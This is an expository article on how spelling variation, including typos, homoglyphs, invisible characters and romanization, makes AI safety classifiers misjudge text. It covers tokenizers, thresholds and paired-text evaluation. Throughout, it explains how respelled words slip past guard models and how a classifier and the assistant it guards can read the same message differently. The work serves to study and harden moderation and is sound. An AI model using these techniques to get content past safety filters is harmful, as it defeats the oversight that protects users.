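# Orthographic variation as a failure mode of AI safety classifiers

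## Safety classifiers and the ways text departs from standard spelling

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chat assistants use these classifiers to catch requests for harmful help and replies that provide it. The classifier is separate from the assistant, so a company can update one without retraining the other. Orthographic variation is any change in how a message is written that its readers can still understand, such as a typo, a phonetic spelling, Hindi in Latin letters, or a word with an asterisk in the middle. People usually understand such text with little effort, but a classifier trained mostly on standard spelling may misread it and pass a harmful message or block a harmless one.

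### One message through the pipeline

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the checks with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. Before the assistant answers, the input classifier labels the question "safe", and the system passes it on. The assistant could still refuse to answer, but that would be its own decision, learned in safety training, and would not involve a classifier. In the example, the assistant answers by advising the user to go to the zoo and steal one. The output classifier checks this reply before it is delivered and labels it "unsafe", under the category of criminal planning. An input check alone would have let the advice through, because the question was harmless.

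Refusals make the output classifier's task harder, because a reply that declines a harmful request is harmless but often mentions the harmful topic. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) both describe guard models trained to label refusal separately from harm.

A classifier's label has no effect until other software acts on it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) calls an unsafe verdict "a triage signal" and leaves it to the surrounding application to block, refuse or rewrite. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one commercial example, the filter for models on its Azure cloud service. If the filter blocks a message to the model, the developer's program receives an error. If it blocks the model's reply, the program usually receives a code identifying the filter as the reason instead of text.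 If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered.

The checks need not run one after another. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard receives the user's message at the same time as the assistant, then labels the reply piece by piece as the assistant produces it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes merging the two checks into a single classifier that reads the reply together with the message that prompted it, because a reply in code words can look innocent on its own. In that system, a first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier.

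### Two designs

One common design is an encoder with a classification layer. The encoder converts the whole text, in a single pass, into a fixed-length list of numbers *h*. The classification layer multiplies that list by a table of learned weights *W* to give one number per label, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest number. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) built LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier of this kind with three classification layers on the same encoder: one for harm in the request, one for harm in the reply, and one for whether the reply complies or refuses. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained far fewer parameters to build a classifier for the Singapore government. They left an existing OpenAI encoder unchanged and trained only the layers on top, which have 0.85 million parameters and take under two minutes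 to retrain. The drawback is that if the encoder represents a respelled word badly, the trained layers receive only that bad representation.

The other design is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Llama Guard receives an instruction, a list of harm categories and the conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated. PolyGuard works the same way in 17 languages. The generative version of Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects and adds a middle label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that many of the strongest open guard models use this design, while encoders are mostly used for narrower tasks, such as detecting attempts to override an assistant's instructions. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard combines the two designs by attaching classification layers to a language model.

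Encoders tend to be much faster than language models. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) measured about 245 conversations per second for a 150-million-parameter encoder and 1.3 for the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on the same machine. Much of that gap comes from the difference in size. The guard model of Oblakov and colleagues is also a language model, but it has only 0.6 billion parameters and writes a single token (a unit of text, often part of a word). It took 14 milliseconds to return a verdict, compared with 86 for Llama Guard 4. The two designs can be similarly accurate. Na's encoder averaged 82.9 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. A language model trained on the same data, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, averaged 82.05.

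Both designs receive their text from a tokenizer, a program that splits it into tokens, so respelling a word can change the sequence of tokens either one receives.

### From score to decision

Behind each label stands a score, usually between 0 and 1. An encoder's score is the probability that its classification layer gives to "harmful". For Llama Guard it is the probability of the first word of the verdict. The system flags the text when the score reaches a threshold:

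flag *x* if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*

Suppose a mildly insulting message scores 0.62 in standard spelling and 0.44 after a respelling. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the original and passes the respelled copy. At 0.4 it flags both, and at 0.7 it passes both. The respelling lowers the score by 0.18 in every case, but it changes the classifier's decision only when the threshold lies between the two scores.

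The false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that a classifier passes as safe, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as harmful. Lowering the threshold for flagging a text can reduce false negatives but risks more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Operators generally want very few false positives. Anthropic, for example, reported that its system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. Even when Na set thresholds so that each classifier flagged 1% of harmless texts, the encoder caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard model only 10.1%. The reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves few useful places to set a threshold.

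The right threshold depends on policy. The Qwen Team scored its largest generative model twice, once counting "controversial" as unsafe (strict) and once counting it as safe (loose). On the ToxicChat benchmark, F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, whose annotators drew a different line between safe and unsafe, the order reversed, with 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. *PGuard* (2026) describes separate thresholds for each harm category and for messages and replies. Oblakov and colleagues use one fixed threshold of 0.5 and do not calibrate it by language. With a single threshold, a classifier will miss disproportionately more unsafe text in any language or style of writing that it tends to score low.

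### Kinds of orthographic variation

Some departures from standard spelling are errors, such as "stuipd" for "stupid". Many come from habit. People spell by ear ("nite"), drop diacritics ("manana" for Spanish "mañana"), or use romanization, writing in Latin letters a language that has another standard script ("aap kaise ho", Hindi for "how are you"). They also use code-mixing, combining two or more languages in one message ("so hungry, jom makan", where the Malay words mean "let's go eat"). Some spellings convey tone. "Sooooo stupid" is more emphatic than "so stupid", and perhaps more affectionate. People also change spellings to conceal words, as when somebody types "st*pid" to get past a filter.

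Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that people in multilingual societies routinely mix languages and write one language in another's script, yet most safety evaluations contain no mixed-language text. A classifier can support many languages and still be trained mostly on standard spelling. Of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples, 1.47 million are machine translations, and translation software normally produces standard spelling. Kumar and colleagues also included 0.43 million examples from real multilingual conversations, and found that these made their models more robust on code-mixed text. The Qwen Team also relied on translation, and one of its quality checks looked for mixed languages, so code-mixed text may well have counted as a defect.

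A second way to sort the variation is by what changes in the text, whatever the reason for it.

| What changes | Mild example | How it happens innocently | How it serves concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | "stoopid" | spelling by ear, joking | avoiding a listed word |
| Spacing | "stu pid" | a slip on a phone keyboard | splitting a listed word |
| Script | "ghbdtn" for Russian "привет" ("hello") | typing with the keyboard still set to English | making Russian words unrecognizable |
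| Invisible characters | "stupid" with a soft hyphen inside, unchanged on screen | copying text from a web page | breaking up a word without a visible trace |

A change of script can also be as small as one character. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different Unicode number, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". Somebody may put one into "banana" on purpose, or type one by accident after switching keyboards halfway through the word.

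The same nonstandard form can be innocent or deliberate, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. Research terminology tends to blur this distinction. Oblakov and colleagues use "surface obfuscation" for changes to a text's form that keep its meaning, and their test alterations include wrong keyboard layout, all lower case and informal rewriting. Many people write in these ways every day with nothing to hide. A classifier that treats odd spelling as evidence of bad intent will catch some disguised text, but it will also block people who forgot to switch keyboard layouts.

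### Testing with paired texts

To isolate the effect of spelling, a tester scores the same item in standard and altered spelling and keeps its label unchanged. Comparing a set of messages in standard spelling with a different set in nonstandard spelling would mix the effect of spelling with those of topic and length. Keeping the label is fair only while readers can still recover the meaning, so if an alteration makes a threat unreadable, a classifier's failure to flag it should hardly count as a miss.

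This example uses an invented set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, each in two forms. The table counts a classifier's decisions on each form.

| Standard form → altered form | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| flagged → flagged | 74 | 4 |
| flagged → passed | 6 | 1 |
| passed → flagged | 16 | 30 |
| passed → passed | 4 | 65 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- **False-negative rate.** In standard form the classifier passes 16 + 4 = 20 of the 100 harmful messages, or 20%. In altered form it passes 6 + 4 = 10, or 10%.
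- **False-positive rate.** In standard form it flags 4 + 1 = 5 of the 100 harmless messages, or 5%. In altered form it flags 4 + 30 = 34, or 34%.
- **Flip rate**, the share of decisions that change. The changes are 6 + 16 + 1 + 30 = 53 out of 200, or 26.5%.
- **Retained accuracy**, the share of correct decisions that stay correct. In standard form the classifier is right about 80 harmful and 95 harmless messages, 175 in all. It is still right about 74 + 65 = 139 of them after the change, or 79.4%.

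A tester who used only the harmful messages would report that detection rose from 80% to 90% and might conclude that the classifier copes well with altered spelling. But the number of harmless messages it blocks also rose, from 5 to 34. The flip rate counts a newly caught insult and a newly blocked greeting as one flip each, so it doesn't show whether the classifier became more or less accurate. Retained accuracy leaves out the 25 messages that the classifier got wrong before the change, 17 of which it got right afterwards.

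In a Russian test by Oblakov and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of harmful requests in clean text and 16% in altered text, while its false-positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. The clean and altered portions do not match item for item, so a different mix of messages may explain part of the shift. Their own model flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in clean text and 26.2% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Seven of the nineteen benchmark groups in their comparison contain no harmless texts, so they cannot be used to measure false positives.

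A combined score such as F1 can also hide an increase in flagging. Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to texts in Singlish, Singapore's mixed form of English. F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6 for LionGuard 2 and from 64.0 to 52.2 for OpenAI's moderation service, but rose from 58.4 to 64.2 for the older LionGuard 1. The misspellings are unlikely to have made the texts easier to understand. The rise could have come from LionGuard 1 flagging more texts of all kinds, but F1 alone cannot confirm or rule this out.

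Reporting only false positives misleads in the opposite way. Sabadin and colleagues found that, by this measure, a system can look fairest to the language it handles worst, because a classifier that recognizes little in a language also flags little.

False positives matter more in real traffic than the invented set suggests, because harmless messages make up a larger share of real traffic. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and all 10,000 use altered spelling. At the rates above, the classifier would catch 10 more harmful messages than it would in standard spelling, but it would also block 2,871 more harmless ones.

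## How subword tokenizers split a respelled word

When a classifier gives "idiot" and "idi0t" different scores, the difference starts in the tokenizer, which turns a message into a list of numbers before the classifier processes it. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces of text, each with its own number. A common word is often a single piece, but a respelled word usually isn't, so the classifier receives it as several shorter pieces that also appear in unrelated words.

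### Before the splitting starts

The pipeline usually begins with Unicode normalization, which replaces different encodings of the same character with a single one. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) describes a widely used tokenizer that by default applies the NFKC standard, which, for example, turns the full-width Latin letters found in Japanese text into ordinary ones. The model never receives any detail that normalization removed, and decoding the tokens returns the normalized text, not the original. NFKC leaves "idi0t" unchanged because zero and the letter o are different characters.

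The tokenizer next pre-splits the text, cutting it into words at spaces and often at punctuation. Song, Salcianu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* that the tokenizer of BERT, an encoder from Google, cuts at both. Later steps work inside each word and cannot join pieces across a cut, so this tokenizer treats "st*pid" as three words: "st", "*" and "pid". The rules vary between tokenizers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that GPT-2's tokenizer always separates "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokenizer for the multilingual model BLOOM can keep it whole. SentencePiece treats a space as one more symbol and can skip pre-splitting, which suits Chinese and Japanese because they are written without spaces between words.

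When a tokenizer relies on spaces, a missing space can produce real words the writer never meant. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization*, ran words together on purpose. Without its space, "moves table" was split into "move" and "stable", and "sixth island" into "six", "this" and "land". Models as strong as GPT-4o gave wrong answers to questions about such sentences. This is a different problem for a classifier than meaningless fragments, because a wrong but familiar word can raise or lower the score.

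### Three splitting algorithms

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation, and many language models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2, have used it since. Training starts from single characters. The program counts how often each pair of neighboring pieces occurs in a large text, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats this for as many merges as the developer chooses. One example in the paper is a tiny text with "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. In this text "e" is followed by "s" nine times, and no pair is more common, so the first merge makes "es" and the second makes "est".

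To split a new word, a BPE tokenizer starts with single characters and applies the merges it has learned. At each step, it applies the earliest-learned merge that fits, at the leftmost place where it fits, and it stops when none fits (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023). Two popular programs order the steps slightly differently, but *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* proves that they give the same result for any list in which the merge that creates a piece comes before the merges that use it. The tokenizer never undoes a merge, so an early merge can block a later one.

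WordPiece, the algorithm in BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging. It picks the pair that most raises the probability of the training text, which favors pieces that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Unlike BPE, it splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary piece that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches the beginning of what remains, and so on. The mark "##" shows that a piece continues a word, so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son". If at any point no piece matches, the tokenizer replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. One character missing from the vocabulary can cause this, and all words replaced this way receive the same number. Many other tokenizers avoid the problem by including in their vocabulary the 256 byte values that computers use to encode every character.

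Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a large vocabulary and shrinking it. The initial vocabulary contains all single characters and the most frequent longer strings in the training text (Kudo, 2018, *Subword Regularization*). The algorithm estimates a probability for each piece and calculates how much less probable the training text would be without it. It keeps the most useful pieces, for example the top 80%, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. It never removes single characters, so it can split any word made of known characters.

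A Unigram tokenizer then compares whole segmentations of a text and picks the most probable:

*x̂* = argmax over *x* ∈ *S*(*X*) of *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₘ)

Here *X* is the text, *S*(*X*) is the set of all the ways to cut it into vocabulary pieces, and *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of the *i*-th piece. The formula assumes that pieces occur independently. Since every factor is below 1, each extra piece lowers the product, so the tokenizer tends to choose a few long pieces over many short ones. The number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text, but the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable one without listing them all.

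### One word in two spellings

Take a small BPE tokenizer that has learned four merges, in this order: i+d, i+o, io+t and id+iot.

| Merge | "idiot" | "idi0t" |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | i, d, i, o, t | i, d, i, 0, t |
| i+d | id, i, o, t | id, i, 0, t |
| i+o | id, io, t | no change |
| io+t | id, iot | no change |
| id+iot | idiot | no change |

The zero stops the second merge, and the last two merges depend on the second, so changing one of the word's five characters produces four tokens instead of one.

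The other algorithms can produce the same pieces. A WordPiece vocabulary with "idiot", "id", "##i", "##0" and "##t" keeps "idiot" as one token but splits "idi0t" into four. Without "##0", all of "idi0t" becomes a single "unknown" token. For Unigram, suppose that "id" has probability 0.002, "i" 0.02 and "d" 0.01. Keeping "id" together is then ten times as probable as splitting it (0.002 against 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002), so "idi0t" again becomes "id", "i", "0", "t".

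The tokenizer then replaces each piece with its number, and the model receives only the numbers. In an example from Kudo, the same vocabulary can encode "Hello world" as 13586, 137, 255 or, if the text is split differently, as 320, 7363, 255. Nothing in the numbers themselves shows that both lists spell the same text.

The model uses each number to look up an embedding, a list of values that it learned for that token during training. An ordinary embedding does not contain the token's spelling, so the model has no direct way to detect that "idi0t" is one character away from "idiot". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen variants of "strawberry" that differ only in capital letters, a leading space or an attached punctuation mark. GPT-4's tokenizer needs 22 different tokens to write them, and a model has to learn from examples that all the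 variants refer to the same fruit. Rabe and colleagues also trained a small language model and asked it how often a given letter occurs in a word. It was right 12.6% of the time. When they added information about each token's bytes to the embeddings, the figure rose to 27.4%.

The simplest possible classifier shows what this can do to a score. Shrink each embedding to a single weight, add up the weights of the tokens in the message, add a constant (the bias) of −1.5, and convert the total *z* into a probability:

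*P*(harmful) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

In this invented classifier, "idiot" has weight 3, because it appeared in many insults in the training data. That gives *z* = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. The fragments occur in many harmless words, so their weights are small: 0.1 for "id", 0 for "i", 0.2 for "0" and 0.1 for "t". They total 0.4, which gives *z* = 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1 and a probability of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the standard spelling and passes the altered one. Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because a text whose tokens all have weight 0 has a probability of 0.18.

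### How models put the fragments back together

The toy classifier gives "id" the same weight in "idi0t" as in any other word. Nearly all real classifiers are transformers, which recompute each token's representation in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the representation at each position separately. Attention can bring information about "id", "i" and "0" to the position of "t", where the model may recover something close to the whole word. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work from 2022 that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which reached the model as "Libert" and "arian".

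Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, measured how often a model recovers a word that has been split into pieces. They took words that Llama 2 normally receives as one token, cut them at random into two to five pieces, and checked after each layer whether the representation at the last piece was closer to the original word than to any other in the vocabulary. The recovery rate began to climb after the fourth of the model's 32 layers and peaked at more than 80% about halfway through. When they repeated the test with typos, made by swapping, deleting or inserting a character, the peak fell to about 40%. The share of words recovered in at least one layer was 93.2% for cut words and 66% for misspelled ones. A cut word still has all its letters in order, so most of this gap probably comes from the changed letters rather than the splitting.

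The more recent *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) locates the mechanism. It compares words that share a fragment but differ in how well the same model rebuilds them. From "po" and "or", the model produced a representation very similar to that of "poor" (0.91, where 1 is identical). From "err" and "or", it did much worse at "error" (0.48). Both words end in the same fragment, so the difference must come from the earlier one. When the researchers copied the output of a single attention step in the model's second layer (Layer 1, counting from zero) from the successful word into the failed one, the result moved 53% of the way toward the successful word.

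They then used pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". Copying the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53%. So attention delivers information about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last one. Longer sequences of fragments take more layers to combine. Two fragments needed the layers up to Layer 2, and six needed the layers up to Layer 6.

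Busigin and Pinter found this division of labor in all twelve language models they tested. Models whose attention uses the distance between tokens generally finished within one to five layers, while models that learn a separate marker for each position in the text needed five to ten. These depths aren't directly comparable with the much deeper halfway point in Kaplan and colleagues' test, because the two studies measured different things. Busigin and Pinter looked for the layer at which the information needed to rebuild the word is in place, while Kaplan and colleagues looked for the layer at which the representation most resembles the word itself.

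Where a word is split matters, as well as how many pieces it is split into. After "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Busigin and Pinter could detect such failures early, with a simple test on the representation after Layer 2. The test separated successful from failed words with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they had left out the middle 60% of cases, which makes the task easier. A guard model could perhaps use a similar test to detect words it has failed to put together, but their experiments used only correctly spelled words.

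*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) adds that models tend to rebuild a word by recovering longer and longer beginnings of it before recovering the whole word. It reports this pattern in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

When a word is actually misspelled, the rest of the sentence helps a model recover it. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition and looked for neurons that were more active than with the clean text. To rule out an effect of splitting alone, they compared each typo with a correctly spelled version cut into the same number of tokens. Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 all had many neurons that responded to typos in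 their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had them in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues think the early and late neurons use neighboring fragments, while the middle ones use the wider context. If they are right, a respelled insult should be harder to recover when it is the whole message than when it appears in a full sentence.

The evidence that these neurons repair typos is weaker. Switching off the most responsive 0.5% in the smallest Gemma 2 model reduced its accuracy on definitions with a typo from 86% to 73%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so the neurons are evidently not specific to typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disturb.

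Models can do well on text with unusual splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models the same English text with randomly chosen splits. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. When every character was its own token, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Models that had not yet been instruction-tuned produced nonsense when given such input. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models can interpret the text but treat it as misspelled and imitate the misspelling in their output. This weakness may matter less for a classifier, which writes at most a verdict.

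The English result does not carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages. Random splits reduced the performance of Llama 3.1 by about 24%, a newer Qwen model by 11% and Gemma 3 by 10%. The Llama figure is about twice the loss that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, although the benchmarks differ. Losses were greater in languages with higher fertility, meaning those where the tokenizer already splits each word into more pieces.

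None of these studies tested a safety classifier. Guard models that write their verdicts are also language models, so they probably use the same mechanism. This is less certain for encoders. In the models tested, a token can draw only on earlier text, so the models assemble a word at its last fragment. Encoders typically attend to text on both sides and may assemble the word at a different position. Recovering a word also doesn't guarantee the right label, because a classifier must have learned to treat the recovered form as it treats the standard one.

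### When the classifier and the assistant use different tokenizers

A classifier often has a different tokenizer from the assistant it protects, so the two receive different pieces of the same message. Altıntaş and colleagues give the Turkish example "gün sayısı" ("day count"), written with a spacing error. The multilingual BERT tokenizer splits it into "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı", keeping the word for "day" intact. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer breaks up that word, producing "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". A classifier with the BERT tokenizer would have the better starting point here, but the assistant could have the advantage with another message.

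How a tokenizer splits a respelled word depends largely on the text from which it learned its vocabulary. As Altıntaş and colleagues point out, a tokenizer trained on web pages is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one trained on edited prose. If the assistant's tokenizer has a token for "stoopid" and the classifier's does not, the assistant receives a single token that appeared in thousands of playful and hostile messages in its training data. The classifier is given fragments of the word instead, and may pass an insult that the assistant recognizes.

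Normalization can give the assistant and the classifier different text before either tokenizer splits it. If only the assistant's tokenizer applies NFKC, letters in a decorative Unicode style reach the assistant as plain text but reach the classifier as rare symbols. The mismatch is much less dangerous if only the classifier's tokenizer applies NFKC, because the classifier then gets the plain text.

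A message that the classifier misses can do harm only if the assistant can still interpret it, so a tester needs to try the respelled text on both models.

A shared tokenizer removes these differences. Llama Guard, for instance, builds on Llama 2 and uses its tokenizer, so it and a Llama 2 assistant receive the same token IDs. They can still differ in how well they put the fragments together, perhaps partly because guard models are often smaller than the assistants they protect. With one typo in the definition, the three Gemma 2 models that Tsuji and colleagues tested scored 86%, 93% and 95%, from smallest to largest. Altıntaş and colleagues found a smaller effect of size when they trained three sizes of one model with the same tokenizer and data. The models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters lost 26% of their accuracy on altered text, and the one with 7 billion lost 22%.

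### Tokenizer family as a predictor of failure

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found in *TokenBreak* that a kind of edit that left text understandable to its intended recipient caused classifiers with BPE and WordPiece tokenizers to fail, while those with Unigram tokenizers resisted it. The tokenizer generally comes with the model, so knowing which model a classifier builds on can be enough to predict this failure. BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece, RoBERTa uses BPE, and ALBERT uses Unigram.

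Unigram classifiers also have weaknesses. Comparing whole segmentations helps only if the familiar word remains intact, and "idi0t" no longer contains "idiot". The probability formula does not account for meaning or context, so the most probable pieces may not be the most informative.

In the TokSuite experiment, Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models, each with about a billion parameters, that were identical except for their tokenizers. They tested the models on easy multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then on the same questions with changes made by native speakers, including typos, romanization, missing accents and decorative characters. The table shows the share of accuracy that each group lost. The models are not classifiers, but comparing them isolates the effect of the tokenizer, which comparing existing guard models could not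 do.

| Tokenizer | All changes | Missing or altered diacritics | Decorative Unicode characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE (ten tokenizers) | 22–27% | 34–55% | 53–61% |
| WordPiece (multilingual BERT) | 24% | 44% | 61% |
| Unigram (XGLM) | 22% | 49% | 11% |

Overall, the ten BPE tokenizers differ more from one another than the WordPiece tokenizer differs from the Unigram one. On diacritics, the BPE tokenizers range from 34% (BLOOM) to 55% (Llama 3.2), a spread of 21 percentage points. The table includes only one WordPiece and one Unigram tokenizer, so it provides little evidence about either family as a whole.

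XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, does unusually well only on decorative characters, which Altıntaş and colleagues attribute to its NFKC normalization. A BPE tokenizer could apply the same step. Across the other kinds of change, XGLM's average loss is 23%, slightly worse than the 21% for all fourteen models.

TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer in the experiment, belongs to none of the three families. It lost 17% on average, with a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens learned entirely from English, though its model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it does well because it is consistent. For example, many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space, while TokenMonster has one for both. Neither vocabulary size nor fertility explained the differences between tokenizers. A tokenizer's family can predict how a classifier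 will respond to one particular edit, but it is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle the variety of spellings people actually use.

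## Refusals and output checks when spelling changes

An assistant sometimes understands a respelled request well enough to answer it but doesn't recognize it as harmful, and so doesn't refuse. If the input classifier has also missed the request, the output classifier is the last check before a harmful reply reaches the user.

### How much altered text models can understand

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, tested comprehension with GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems. Accuracy is a fair measure of comprehension here because a model that misreads a problem will rarely give the right number. The researchers left the instructions in standard spelling and altered the problems in three ways. For typos, they deleted one letter of a word, replaced another, swapped two neighboring letters and inserted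 a random one, which is far more damage than most people do to a single word. For shuffling, they put all the letters of a word in random order. They applied both changes to between 30% and 100% of the words longer than two letters. For the third change, they added one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one. The text looks the same on screen, but the tokenizer splits every word into single letters with noise between them.

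The tests covered DeepSeek-V3.1, two Llama models with 70 billion parameters each, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Some ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which they write out their thinking before they answer. The table gives the percentage of problems that two of the Qwen3 models solved.

| Model | Unaltered | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, all words | Shuffled, 30% of words | Shuffled, all words | One invisible character | Three invisible characters |
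|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 95 | 50 | 3 | 86 | 72 | 66 | 20 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 96 | 68 | 7 | 92 | 58 | 80 | 37 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94 | 48 | 1 | 72 | 41 | 43 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 96 | 62 | 3 | 82 | 38 | 58 | 2 |

The larger model solved 72% of the problems when the letters in every word were shuffled, although people find such text almost unreadable. Typos did more damage, and no model solved more than 16% of the problems with typos in every word. This is probably because typos remove information. A word with four typos has lost some of its letters and gained others, while a shuffled word still has all of them.

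The ranking of the models depends on the kind of change. DeepSeek in reasoning mode did best with invisible characters, solving 88.5% of problems when there was one per visible character and 70.6% when there were three. Llama 3.1 solved only 10% with one invisible character per visible character, but it solved 62.5% when 30% of words had typos, more than the much larger Qwen3 235B solved without reasoning.

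Typos as dense as these are rare in real messages. When Zhuo and colleagues applied the four kinds of error separately, none reduced accuracy by more than about 40%, with deletions doing the most harm and insertions the least. Lighter errors can still cause problems. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) changed one character per affected word, in 5% to 30% of words, and notes that even one changed character can split a word into rare or unusual tokens.

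Small models lose the most accuracy. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 59% to 17% when 30% of words had typos. Splitting every word into single characters, without typos, cut its accuracy from 59% to 24%, while the 30-billion-parameter model only fell from 94% to 91%. Several guard models are as small as the 0.6-billion model, including the smallest Qwen3Guard and the one that Oblakov and colleagues built. They may lose less accuracy than these results suggest, because labeling a message is easier than solving a math problem and guard models are specially trained for it. Still, a large assistant can probably understand some messages that a small classifier in front of it can't.

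### Explicit and implicit recovery

Zhuo and colleagues identified two ways models recover altered text. In the explicit one, the model writes out a clean copy of the problem and then solves that copy. They sorted the replies that Qwen3 30B, with reasoning mode off, gave to problems with one invisible character for each visible one.

| What the model wrote first | Share of replies | Correct answers within the group |
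|---|---|---|
| An accurate clean copy | 22% | 93% |
| A faulty clean copy | 45% | 28% |
| No clean copy | 33% | 33% |

When the model copied a problem inaccurately, it scored no better than when it didn't copy at all. Its high score on accurately copied problems doesn't prove that copying helps, because those may be the problems it already understood. In a more informative test, the model was told to remove the meaningless characters first. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 66%, and with one worked example it reached 79%. Llama 3.1 went from 10% to 16% with the instruction and to 51% with the example. The instruction also described what was wrong with the text, which may account for part of the gain.

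Rewriting the problems helped less when the errors were visible. With 30% of words shuffled, Qwen3 30B solved 76% of problems when it had to rewrite them and 69% when it was not allowed to. With typos in 30% of words, rewriting made almost no difference (49% with it, 48% without), and with typos in 70% of words it made results worse (9% with it, 15% without). When too many letters are missing, the model has to guess what the problem was, and it then solves the guessed version.

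The other mechanism is implicit and works inside the model's layers. When Qwen3 wrote a clean copy, it wrote whole words. For example, given the letters of "the" separated by invisible characters, it produced "the" as one token instead of spelling it out. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model had already recovered the word internally and that the clean copy mainly helps it understand the problem as a whole. This agrees with the evidence that models rebuild words from fragments.

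The mechanism behind the implicit recovery is less certain. In Qwen3 14B, some attention heads (parallel parts of an attention step) drew mostly on the visible characters rather than the noise. For shuffled words, the researchers credit a common way of encoding position that keeps nearby characters close together, so that the model can treat them as a set, but they did not test this by changing the encoding. The recovery is clearly not a fixed rule for deleting noise, because such a rule would work equally well on a text of any length. When the researchers put an irrelevant story before each problem and added invisible characters to both, accuracy dropped from 43% to 37% with a short story and to 5% with a long one. When the noise was typos instead, the story raised accuracy slightly. The model also solved 67% of the problems when the same invisible character appeared throughout, but only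 about 2% when the characters were drawn at random from a set of 256.

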